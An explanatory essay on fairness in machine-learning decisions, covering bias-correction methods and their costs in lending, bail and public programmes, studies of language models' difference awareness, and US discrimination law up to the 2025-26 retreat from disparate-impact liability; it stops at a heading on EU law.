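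Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four value-based question sets. Their method makes a model decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment before answering the question. Compared with four other ways of prompting, including one that gave the model a pair of worked examples from the same set, it produced the highest difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

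Some models also had identifiable internal units associated with each kind of treatment. Switching off the units linked to different treatment reduced difference awareness by 17% on average, and switching off those linked to equal treatment reduced accuracy on the equal-treatment questions by 35%. This supports the view that the models had some capacity for both. But the two-step method did not remove the problem. Models sometimes fell back on equal treatment in the first step, and giving them the correct answer to that step did not always improve their final answer. The count of 28 is also based only on difference awareness, which a model can raise by drawing distinctions too readily.

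*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) avoids this weakness by reporting two accuracy figures. It uses 1,819 questions from three of the sets, limited to comparisons between Black and White people or between women and men. Of these, 1,121 call for different treatment and 698 for equal treatment. The paper equates accuracy on the equal-treatment questions with contextual awareness, but a model that always chose equal treatment would get all 698 right without ever correctly distinguishing one group from another.

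## What it costs to reduce one disparity

If a model falls short on the fairness measure an organisation has chosen, developers can change its training data, its training objective, or the threshold that turns its scores into decisions. Researchers call these changes pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, respectively. Each can reduce a disparity but usually leaves somebody worse off. In the best-known studies, the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly a third of a lender's profit.

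### Changing the training data

Suppose an employer has records of 50 men, 30 of whom it hired, and 50 women, 10 of whom it hired. A model trained on these records will probably learn to favour men, even if developers delete applicants' sex. Reweighting makes some records count for more in training and others for less, until sex and hiring are unrelated in the data. The weight of a record is the share of such records one would expect if sex made no difference, divided by their actual share:

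weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

Half the applicants are men and the employer hired 40% of all applicants, so hired men would make up 20% of the records (0.5 × 0.4) if hiring were unrelated to sex. They actually make up 30%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.67 (0.2 ÷ 0.3).

| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |
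| Refused men | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| Refused women | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is 40% for both sexes (20 of 50). During training, a mistake about a hired woman now counts three times as much as a mistake about a hired man.

A model trained on the weighted data will match the employer's past decisions less often, which is a loss only if those decisions were sound. The ten hired women together also have as much influence on the model as the 30 hired men, so if six of the women happened to attend the same university, the model might learn to favour it. Equal rates in the weighted data don't guarantee equal rates among new applicants, so the employer still has to check the rates for new applicants. Amsterdam reweighted the data for its welfare model.

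### Changing the training objective

In ordinary training, a computer looks for the model with the smallest loss, a number that adds up the cost of its errors. Developers can add a penalty for unfairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, write the combined objective as:

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × unfairness

The fairness weight, λ, runs from 0 (ignore fairness) to 1 (ignore everything else). Suppose one model has a loss of 0.20 and a gap of 0.30 between the groups' selection rates, while another has a loss of 0.22 and a gap of 0.10. With λ at 0.05, the first model scores 0.205 and the second 0.214, so training favours the less fair one. With λ at 0.2, the scores are 0.220 and 0.196, and training favours the fairer one.

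Developers can repeat this for many values of λ to trace the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be made fairer without increasing the loss. Buijsman notes that there is no technical answer to which of these models to choose. The penalty can also have unwelcome effects, as it did for women who applied to a computer science programme in male-dominated fields such as machine learning.

### Changing the threshold

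Developers can also leave the model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. If the hypothetical lender kept its threshold of 0.75 for group A and lowered it to 0.65 for group B, it would refuse someone in group A who scored 0.70 and approve someone in group B who scored 0.66. It would then be treating people with similar scores differently, which is unfair to individuals unless the scores understate group B's reliability.

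Equalised odds can require a lottery as well. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro set two thresholds for each group. Applicants above the higher threshold get a loan, those below the lower threshold don't, and those in between get a loan with a certain probability. Two people from the same group with the same score may therefore receive different decisions.

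Changing the data or the objective may not avoid the legal questions that group thresholds raise. Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a wide range of group fairness measures, the rule that best serves the decision-maker at any given level of fairness applies a separate threshold to each group's probabilities of success. This holds wherever in the process developers intervene.

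Wilms and Heitz then examined an existing training method that had no access to the protected trait, using American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. When the method reduced the gap in selection rates to five percentage points, it had in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other, presumably by using other facts as proxies for the trait. They treat the result as a single observation, though they expect other methods to behave similarly.

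### Two studies that found large costs

Hardt, Price and Srebro used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, belonging to Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. They counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. They then imagined a lender that profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated its profit under five lending rules.

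| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one score threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than White or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed the pattern. Equalised odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity did because the scores predicted default less accurately for minorities, and the lender could no longer benefit from its more accurate predictions about White applicants.

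The percentages are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting a real lender's losses, because falling behind on any account is far more common than defaulting on a new loan: an 18% chance of the first corresponds to about a 2% chance of the second. Hardt and colleagues also think it matters who bears the burden of poor predictions. Under a single threshold, people in a group that the lender predicts poorly lose loans because of its errors. Equal opportunity shifts the burden to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better information.

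In bail decisions, reducing a disparity may make the public less safe. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied 3,377 Black and White defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. They trained their own model, without using race, to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. For each fairness condition, they found the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. They compared the results with those of a single threshold chosen only for public safety, averaging over 100 random training and test splits.

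| Condition | Detainees whom the safety-only rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because it would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White ones. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White ones.

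Detaining both groups at the same rate, 30%, would free a quarter of the Black defendants detained under the single threshold and increase the number of White detainees by two-thirds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how one weighs these defendants' liberty against the additional crimes. The estimates also reflect the faults of arrest records and leave out long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, as Mayson does, that support or supervision may work better than detention.

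### When the cost was negligible

Later research found much smaller losses in a different kind of decision. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) looked at programmes that offer help to a fixed number of people or places. Three of their four cases came from work with public bodies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

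| Programme | Number selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Safety inspections of rented housing, San Jose, California | Limited by staffing | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 pupils | Pupils much older than their classmates, and others |
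| Help for classroom funding requests, DonorsChoose | 1,000 requests | Poorer schools and others |

Before any correction, the true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for White people than for others, and the largest disparity, in El Salvador, was about 250%. The researchers chose group thresholds that equalised the rates in one period, then tested them on a later one. Fairness improved substantially in all four cases, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point, and the changes in precision were not statistically significant.

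A one-point fall in precision would mean that the Kansas programme reached five fewer people in need out of 500, or that El Salvador's reached 100 fewer pupils out of 10,000. These losses are small compared with the reduction in disparity. However, the programmes had a fixed number of places, so every person added from one group displaced someone from another. When precision is stable, the programme as a whole does about as well as before, but the people displaced still lose their places.

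Threshold arithmetic helps explain why results vary so much. The invented lender gains £100 from a repaid loan and loses £300 on a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with a score of 0.75. Approving someone with a score of 0.74 costs it £4 on average. At 0.70 the cost is £20, and at 0.50 it is £100. Swapping applicants near the threshold therefore costs the lender little, while approving applicants far below it costs much more. In the four public programmes, the people just below the cut-off may have been almost as likely to need help as those just above it.

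Neither set of results applies to all decisions. Hardt and colleagues studied losses from lending, Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied losses from crime, and both found the largest losses when they required equal selection rates. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised true positive rates in programmes that provide help, and showed that a serious loss is not inevitable. An organisation that believes fairness would cause too great a loss should therefore test that claim on its own data.

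### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Sometimes an organisation can reduce a disparity without losing anything, because its present model is not on the frontier. A less discriminatory model would serve its purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The organisation can look for one by training many models and comparing them. This would not have been enough in Kansas, where every uncorrected model that Rodolfa and colleagues tried had a significant disparity and only the group thresholds removed it. Even when a search fails, a better model may exist.

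Wilms and Heitz offer a way to estimate how much a decision-maker could still improve. An analyst needs to know how the probabilities of success are distributed within each group, but does not need a good prediction for every individual. The analyst uses those distributions to calculate the decision-maker's gain and the disparity for every combination of group thresholds, then keeps the combinations that no other combination beats on both. These form a frontier. In one artificial example, Wilms and Heitz tested about four million combinations. The distance between the decision-maker's current model and the frontier shows how much the decision-maker could increase the gain without increasing the disparity, or reduce the disparity without reducing the gain.

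In the census data, the existing training method fell short of this frontier even where it was most accurate. At that point the best rule applied the same threshold to both groups, so the method's lack of access to the protected trait could not explain the shortfall. A firm using the method could have made more accurate decisions without increasing disparity.

Outside auditors usually know less about a model than its developers do. Wilms and Heitz describe a 2025 method by Cen and colleagues that tests whether a less discriminatory model exists. It uses only test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data its developers used.

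A calculated frontier is only as accurate as the estimated probabilities used to calculate it. The calculation also uses only the information already available about each person, so a lender that gathers better information could improve on its present frontier. The method of Wilms and Heitz handles one measure at a time, so it cannot show how much a decision-maker would lose by satisfying equalised odds, which requires equality on two measures.

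### Groups that nobody tracks

Correcting a disparity in one trait can worsen a disparity in another. Suppose half the men and half the women in the hiring record are over 40. The employer hired 15 of the 25 men in each age group, but the ten women it hired were all in the younger group. Reweighting by sex changes the hiring rates as follows.

| | Original hiring rate | Weighted hiring rate |
|---|---|---|
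| Younger men | 60% | 40% |
| Older men | 60% | 40% |
| Younger women | 40% | 64% |
| Older women | 0% | 0% |

The sexes now have equal rates, but older women have gained nothing, and the gap between younger and older applicants of both sexes has grown from 20 percentage points (50% and 30%) to 30 (53% and 23%). An employer that checked only for sex would consider this a success. Reweighting by sex and age together would not help older women either, because the record contains no hired older women to give more weight to. The employer would need new data or a different label.

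In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off. Even a group that developers track may benefit less reliably if it is small. In Kansas, where Hispanic people made up about 11% of those considered, the correction brought the true positive rates of Black and White people close together over time, but its results for Hispanic people varied much more.

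### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The invented lender would level down if it equalised its approval rates by refusing a randomly chosen half of the applicants it had approved in group A.

Few organisations would do this deliberately, but fairness constraints can have a similar effect. According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Pleiss and colleagues showed that satisfying two compatible measures in practice can still require worse results for one group without better results for any other. The credit study came close to this, because in every racial group, people who would repay a loan found it slightly harder to get one under equalised odds than under equal opportunity.

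The usual figures can also hide levelling down. Wilms and Heitz simulated a decision that helps people who have the predicted trait and harms those who lack it, as a drug with severe side effects might. They measured fairness by the difference between two groups' average benefit. When they required this difference to be below about 0.18, the rule that best served the decision-maker selected the people in one group who were least likely to have the trait. In a hospital, that would mean treating the patients in that group who were least likely to be ill. Someone who saw only the two averages might not notice.

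Critics usually object that levelling down is pointless because the people it is supposed to help gain nothing. Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value among several, so the lottery can consistently be better in one respect and still wrong overall. This reply defends their theory but gives the lender no reason to hold the lottery.

Another reply is that some apparent cases of levelling down actually benefit the other group. If people in both groups bid for the same houses, fewer loans to group A may lower prices for group B. The value of many jobs and university places also depends on who else has them. This reply is weak where the benefit is not competitive, as with medical treatment.

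A third defence, suggested by Hardt and colleagues' point about incentives, is that losses from a constraint push an organisation to improve its predictions, so a temporary loss could lead to better decisions for everyone. This depends on the organisation being able to improve them. Until it does, reliable applicants bear part of the loss.

The most useful response is to choose a different objective. Valdrighi and colleagues compare an egalitarian penalty, based on the gap between two groups, with a Rawlsian one, based on how badly the worse-off group does. In their model, increasing the egalitarian penalty's weight can lower the better-off group's acceptance rate, but increasing the Rawlsian penalty's weight never lowers either group's rate. Some of the gap may remain, but most people who object to unequal approval rates presumably want reliable applicants in group B to get loans, and refusing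 people in group A doesn't help those applicants.

### What happens after the decision

A correction that seems generous at first can harm the people who receive it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, simulated this with the same 2003 credit scores, limited to Black and White people. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability *p*, the expected change is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds.

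A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will approve only people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. People with a 67% to 80% chance would benefit from a loan on average but don't get one, so a fairness rule that reaches them does some good. But demographic parity led the lender to approve so many Black applicants who were likely to default that the group's average score fell. Equal opportunity did not have this effect. When the researchers raised the loss on a default to ten times the profit on a repaid loan, the lender became more cautious, and demographic parity no longer lowered the group's average either.

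These results depend on the assumptions of a simulation. It treats a refusal as having no effect on a person's score, and so ignores harms such as having to borrow at a higher rate elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also found that if a lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, fairness rules cause harm in fewer circumstances. Even so, Buijsman describes a published decision tree for choosing fairness measures that would lead a bank wanting to help a disadvantaged group to choose demographic parity, which could worsen the group's finances.

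An organisation that knows how its decisions affect people can aim directly for the effect it wants. Liu and colleagues suggest setting thresholds to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible, within a limit on the lender's lost profit. Usually nobody knows the exact relationship between a decision and its later effects, but *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that doesn't require this knowledge, as long as the organisation can observe and measure the effect, for example as a change in people's savings. A lender using this method would therefore have to follow its borrowers for longer than it takes to collect a repayment.

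Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a fairer rule that looks costly today can turn out better for everyone. In their model, people's scores change after each decision, before they apply again under the same thresholds. Applicants just below the lender's break-even point cost it little now, and those who repay return as better customers. With the Rawlsian penalty, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight does worse than it could whenever accepting a break-even applicant makes that person, on average, cheaper to serve later than a refusal would. For the same result with the egalitarian penalty, the lender's gain from the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

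They also tested the idea on credit-score data. When the lender's loss counted only the loans it made, rules that gave fairness little weight did worse after deployment than fairer rules. The apparent trade-off came partly from judging every rule on the population as it was before the rule was used.

In the same model, a lender that judges its results by prediction errors instead of money can benefit when borrowers default, because someone whose score has fallen sharply is easy to classify correctly next time. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore caution that better results for the lender do not show that borrowers are better off.

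### Who gains, who loses and by how much

A single figure, such as 93% of the maximum profit, does not show who loses from a correction. The table below shows the gains and losses from two ways the invented lender could equalise its approval rates. It could refuse half the people it approved in group A, or approve another 300 people in group B. The figures for group B assume the best case, in which those 300 include all 60 reliable applicants the lender had refused. The changes in credit scores use Liu and colleagues' assumptions. An organisation could fill in the last column for its own correction.

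| Who is affected | Refuse 300 more in group A | Approve 300 more in group B | Another correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People newly selected | None | 300, of whom 60 repay and 240 default | |
| People no longer selected | 300, of whom 240 would have repaid | None | |
| The organisation | Profit falls from £18,000 to £12,000 | Profit of £18,000 becomes a loss of £48,000 | |
| The same people later | Each misses an average gain of 30 points in credit score | Each loses an average of 105 points | |
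| Groups not tracked | Unknown until the lender compares results by age, disability and other traits | Unknown until the lender compares results by age, disability and other traits | |

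## What discrimination law requires and forbids

The law forbids some corrections for group disparities outright. An American employer that sets a lower pass mark for women on a hiring test breaks a federal statute. If it keeps a single pass mark and hires far fewer women than men, it may have to defend the test in court. European law imposes similar duties. Neither system specifies which fairness measure a developer must use. Since April 2025, the US government has been trying to end liability for unintended disparities.

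### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. If an American employer had used the St George's program to choose staff, that would have been a clear example, because the program lowered applicants' chances if they were women or had non-European names.

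An employer can also break the law without meaning to, under a form of liability called disparate impact. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against the company, even though the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate.

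Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memo from the Justice Department unit that advises federal agencies on the law, sets out how a case proceeds. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". Even then, the person suing can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

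Lawyers usually show a disparate impact by comparing selection rates, as demographic parity does. The employer's defence then depends largely on the label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict. An employer could more easily defend a model that predicts later job performance than one that copies a manager's past choices. The person suing can answer that defence with a less discriminatory model, but often has to look for one without access to the employer's data. A gap in selection rates is therefore enough to start a case but not to decide it, and nothing in the statute requires equal error rates.

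Disparate-impact law doesn't cover every algorithmic decision. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not forbid a neutral law merely because it burdens one race more than another. People who object to an unintended disparity therefore need a statute to rely on. The Court has accepted such claims under the statutes on age discrimination at work (2005) and housing discrimination (2015). Defendants who receive a pretrial risk score have less protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers public bodies that take federal money, but people cannot sue under it over unintended effects. In December 2025, the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules.

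### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for identifying disparate impact. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, officials generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer's model selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women:

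42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so officials would normally count it as evidence of a disparate impact. To reach 0.80, the model would have to select 48 women, six more than it did. The employer could also pass by rejecting eight of the selected men, since 42 ÷ 52 is 0.81, but no woman would gain. The four-fifths guideline is a loose form of demographic parity, which would require a ratio of 1. If the guideline applied to loans, the invented lender would fail with a ratio of 0.50.

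The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. With 100 applicants of each sex, a gap as large as 60 men against 42 women would turn up by chance about once in 100 times even if the model favoured neither sex. With 50 applicants of each sex and the same percentages (30 men and 21 women), it would turn up about seven times in 100. The guidelines therefore let officials discount a low ratio from a small sample, or act on a higher one when the difference is statistically and practically significant.

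The result also depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. A model that selects 98% of men and 90% of women has a selection ratio of 0.92 and passes comfortably, but it rejects women at five times the rate of men.

### When correcting an impact becomes unequal treatment

An employer that finds a ratio of 0.70 may want to change the results, but doing so can be disparate treatment. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used written exams to decide whom to consider for promotion. On the exam for lieutenants, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of about 0.54. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued the city.

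In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Besides a low ratio of minority to white pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had turned down an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

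In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Setting different thresholds for different groups to equalise error rates therefore looks unlawful in hiring. Even if a company successfully argued that a model that ranks résumés is not a "test", the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

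Redesigning a model before using it is legally safer. In *Ricci* the Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity. By analogy, a developer could compare several models that predict equally well, choose the one with the smallest disparity in selection rates, and apply one threshold to everyone. But the justices were discussing exams, and a court might see retraining a model already in use as closer to throwing out the results. A further complication is that, in Wilms and Heitz's census example, a training method with no access to the protected trait still, in effect, moved the groups' thresholds.

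In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down university admissions programmes that gave weight to applicants' race, though it let universities consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. A university that ranked applicants only against others of the same race, and admitted the same share of each group, would therefore almost certainly break the law. Although the case concerned admissions, the Office of Legal Counsel relies on it to argue that the government cannot encourage employers to use racial preferences either.

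### The earlier dispute over fair tests

The 1991 ban on adjusted scores ended an earlier dispute that closely resembled the present one. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 cast suspicion on the tests that employers and universities used, and researchers responded by trying to define a fair test mathematically (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*).

In 1966 Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions for members of a group were consistently too high or too low, an idea close to calibration. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of such bias. Critics objected that her definition ignored differences in error rates between groups. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed instead that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. The invented lender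 meets this standard because it approves 600 people in group A and 300 in group B, the same numbers as would repay. Thorndike recognised that his definition would always conflict with one based only on each individual's predicted performance.

Richard Darlington proved the conflict in the same year by expressing the definitions as correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with later success, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with success, the definitions disagree about how strongly a fair test's scores should correlate with group membership.

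| Definition of a fair test | Calculation | Correlation between scores and group |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | Same as the correlation between success and group | 0.2 |
| Group has no effect on scores beyond its link with success | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Scores are unrelated to group | None | 0 |

No test could meet both Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions of fairness unless it predicted success perfectly or success was unrelated to the group. Computer scientists found the same two exceptions more than 40 years later. Oddly, under Cleary's definition, the worse a test predicts success, the more strongly its scores can be related to the group while the test still counts as fair. If the test's correlation with success fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the figure in the top row would double to 0.8.

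By 1976 researchers had defined the measures now called equal opportunity, predictive parity and equalised odds, but this line of work then came to a halt. Nancy Cole, who had proposed the equal opportunity measure in 1973, wrote in 2001 that the research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair. Others had concluded that statistics could not settle the question. Robert Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models", and he wanted researchers to deal with those values explicitly. Outside the universities, the Association of Black Psychologists had called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969, while defenders of testing worried that interviews would be more subjective.

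In 1981, without an agreed definition of fairness, the US Employment Service, which referred jobseekers to employers, began to report each person's test result as a percentile within their own ethnic group. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that it did so with no public debate. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with averages of 70 and 60 and a standard deviation of 10. If one applicant from each group scored 65, the one from the higher-scoring group would be at the 31st percentile and the other at the 69th, so an employer who saw only the percentiles would think the second applicant much stronger. The practice, which critics called "race-norming", had become highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in 1991.

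### The federal retreat since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the order aims to end reliance on disparate impact liability in every area of law, as far as possible. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute.

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the commission interpreted them. The Office answered on 9 June that they were not. It said the provisions could stand only as a way of detecting employers who probably intended to discriminate, a reading that changes what each side has to prove.

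| | 1978 guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's defence | A study showing that the test is valid for the job | The practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose |
| Finding the cause of the disparity | The employer examines the parts of its selection process | The person suing identifies the practice and proves that it caused the disparity |
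| Alternatives with less impact | The employer looks for them as part of its study | The person suing proves that one exists and works equally well, taking cost into account |

Under the Office's reading, aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer can be liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job. An employer could probably defend a hiring model that predicted performance only slightly better than chance. The person suing would also lose if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative were reasonably debatable. Even a difference of one percentage point in precision between the employer's model and the alternative might be enough to make its effectiveness debatable.

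Several agencies moved in the same direction during 2026:

- On 29 June the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). The change took effect in July.
- On 21 July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger companies count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, dates the requirement to 1966.
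- The Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory because of their effects alone, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported on 23 July.
- On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, gave up disparate-impact cases. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, notes that this matched the position of other agencies, including the bureau that protects borrowers. The FTC argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

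The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. If the agency withdraws them, the four-fifths rule will lose its official source, though courts could still use the ratio as evidence.

Title VII remains in force, and the Office's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* adds that the EEOC had stopped bringing disparate-impact cases before the opinion, and concludes that not much has changed for most employers. Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the Office's arguments in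 court, so the opinion may matter more later.

### The arguments over the retreat

The Office's main argument is that disparate-impact liability gives employers an incentive to discriminate by race. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, it argues, so employers nearly always risk a lawsuit. Their safest response may be to adjust their decisions until the racial proportions look right, as New Haven tried to do. The Office concludes that the government cannot pressure employers to discriminate by race, since it cannot order them to.

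The guidelines increase that pressure by making a proper defence expensive. The Office counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document in one common type of validation study. A small firm that finds a disparity may prefer to reduce it by changing whom it hires. In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that businesses could now hire on performance, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*.

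Burrows, the former EEOC chair, replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race and both sexes. An employer can keep a test that excludes more people from one group if the test is related to the job and no alternative would discriminate less. In 2021 the EEOC obtained relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Burrows thinks the same law gives employers and developers a reason to check that an AI hiring tool predicts job performance. She considers this essential because of the economic pressures behind the market for these tools.

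The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have also published a response. In their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they accuse the Office of mischaracterising how the standard of proof works and misreading the statute's text and purpose.

The critics are right about the text. The Office objects that the EEOC's guidelines create liability for effects alone, but it also quotes the exception for tests that an employer has validated. Its real complaint is that validation is too hard. That is a reason to simplify the requirements, but not obviously a reason to accept any plausible link between a test and the job. *Griggs* is also hard to read as a case about hidden intent, because the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that those findings were doubtful, because Duke Power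 had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss. An employer that could prove its justification only after years of litigation may find it cheaper to change the numbers. But *Ricci* already makes employers liable for doing so without strong evidence, and the Office cites only that case and several judges' warnings, not data on how often employers do it.

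The Office treats refusing an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative as possible evidence of intent to discriminate. Yet it also says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer could therefore face a claim from applicants who lost out if it switched to a fairer model because it was fairer, or from applicants the old model excluded if it didn't switch.

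### Private lawsuits and state laws

The best-known lawsuit over an AI hiring tool doesn't depend on federal agencies, because a job applicant brought it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its platform and had been rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. It reasoned that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers that hand over part of their screening to its software.

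In May 2025 the court let the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday* proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly leaves age discrimination aside, because the Constitution gives governments much more freedom to classify people by age than by race. Even a court that accepted the opinion in full would have no reason to stop the age claim.

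States can also keep or extend the liability that federal agencies have stopped enforcing. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to software that screens applicants. They also make evidence of bias testing relevant to an employer's defence. In July 2026, legislators were considering further duties for employers and developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

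PYMNTS describes a Stanford University study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate. That estimate is based on demographic parity. It would help show disparate impact in court, but the employers could still try to justify the platform's recommendations.

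In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reports advocates' fears that federal policy could hinder state regulation of discriminatory AI.

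### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

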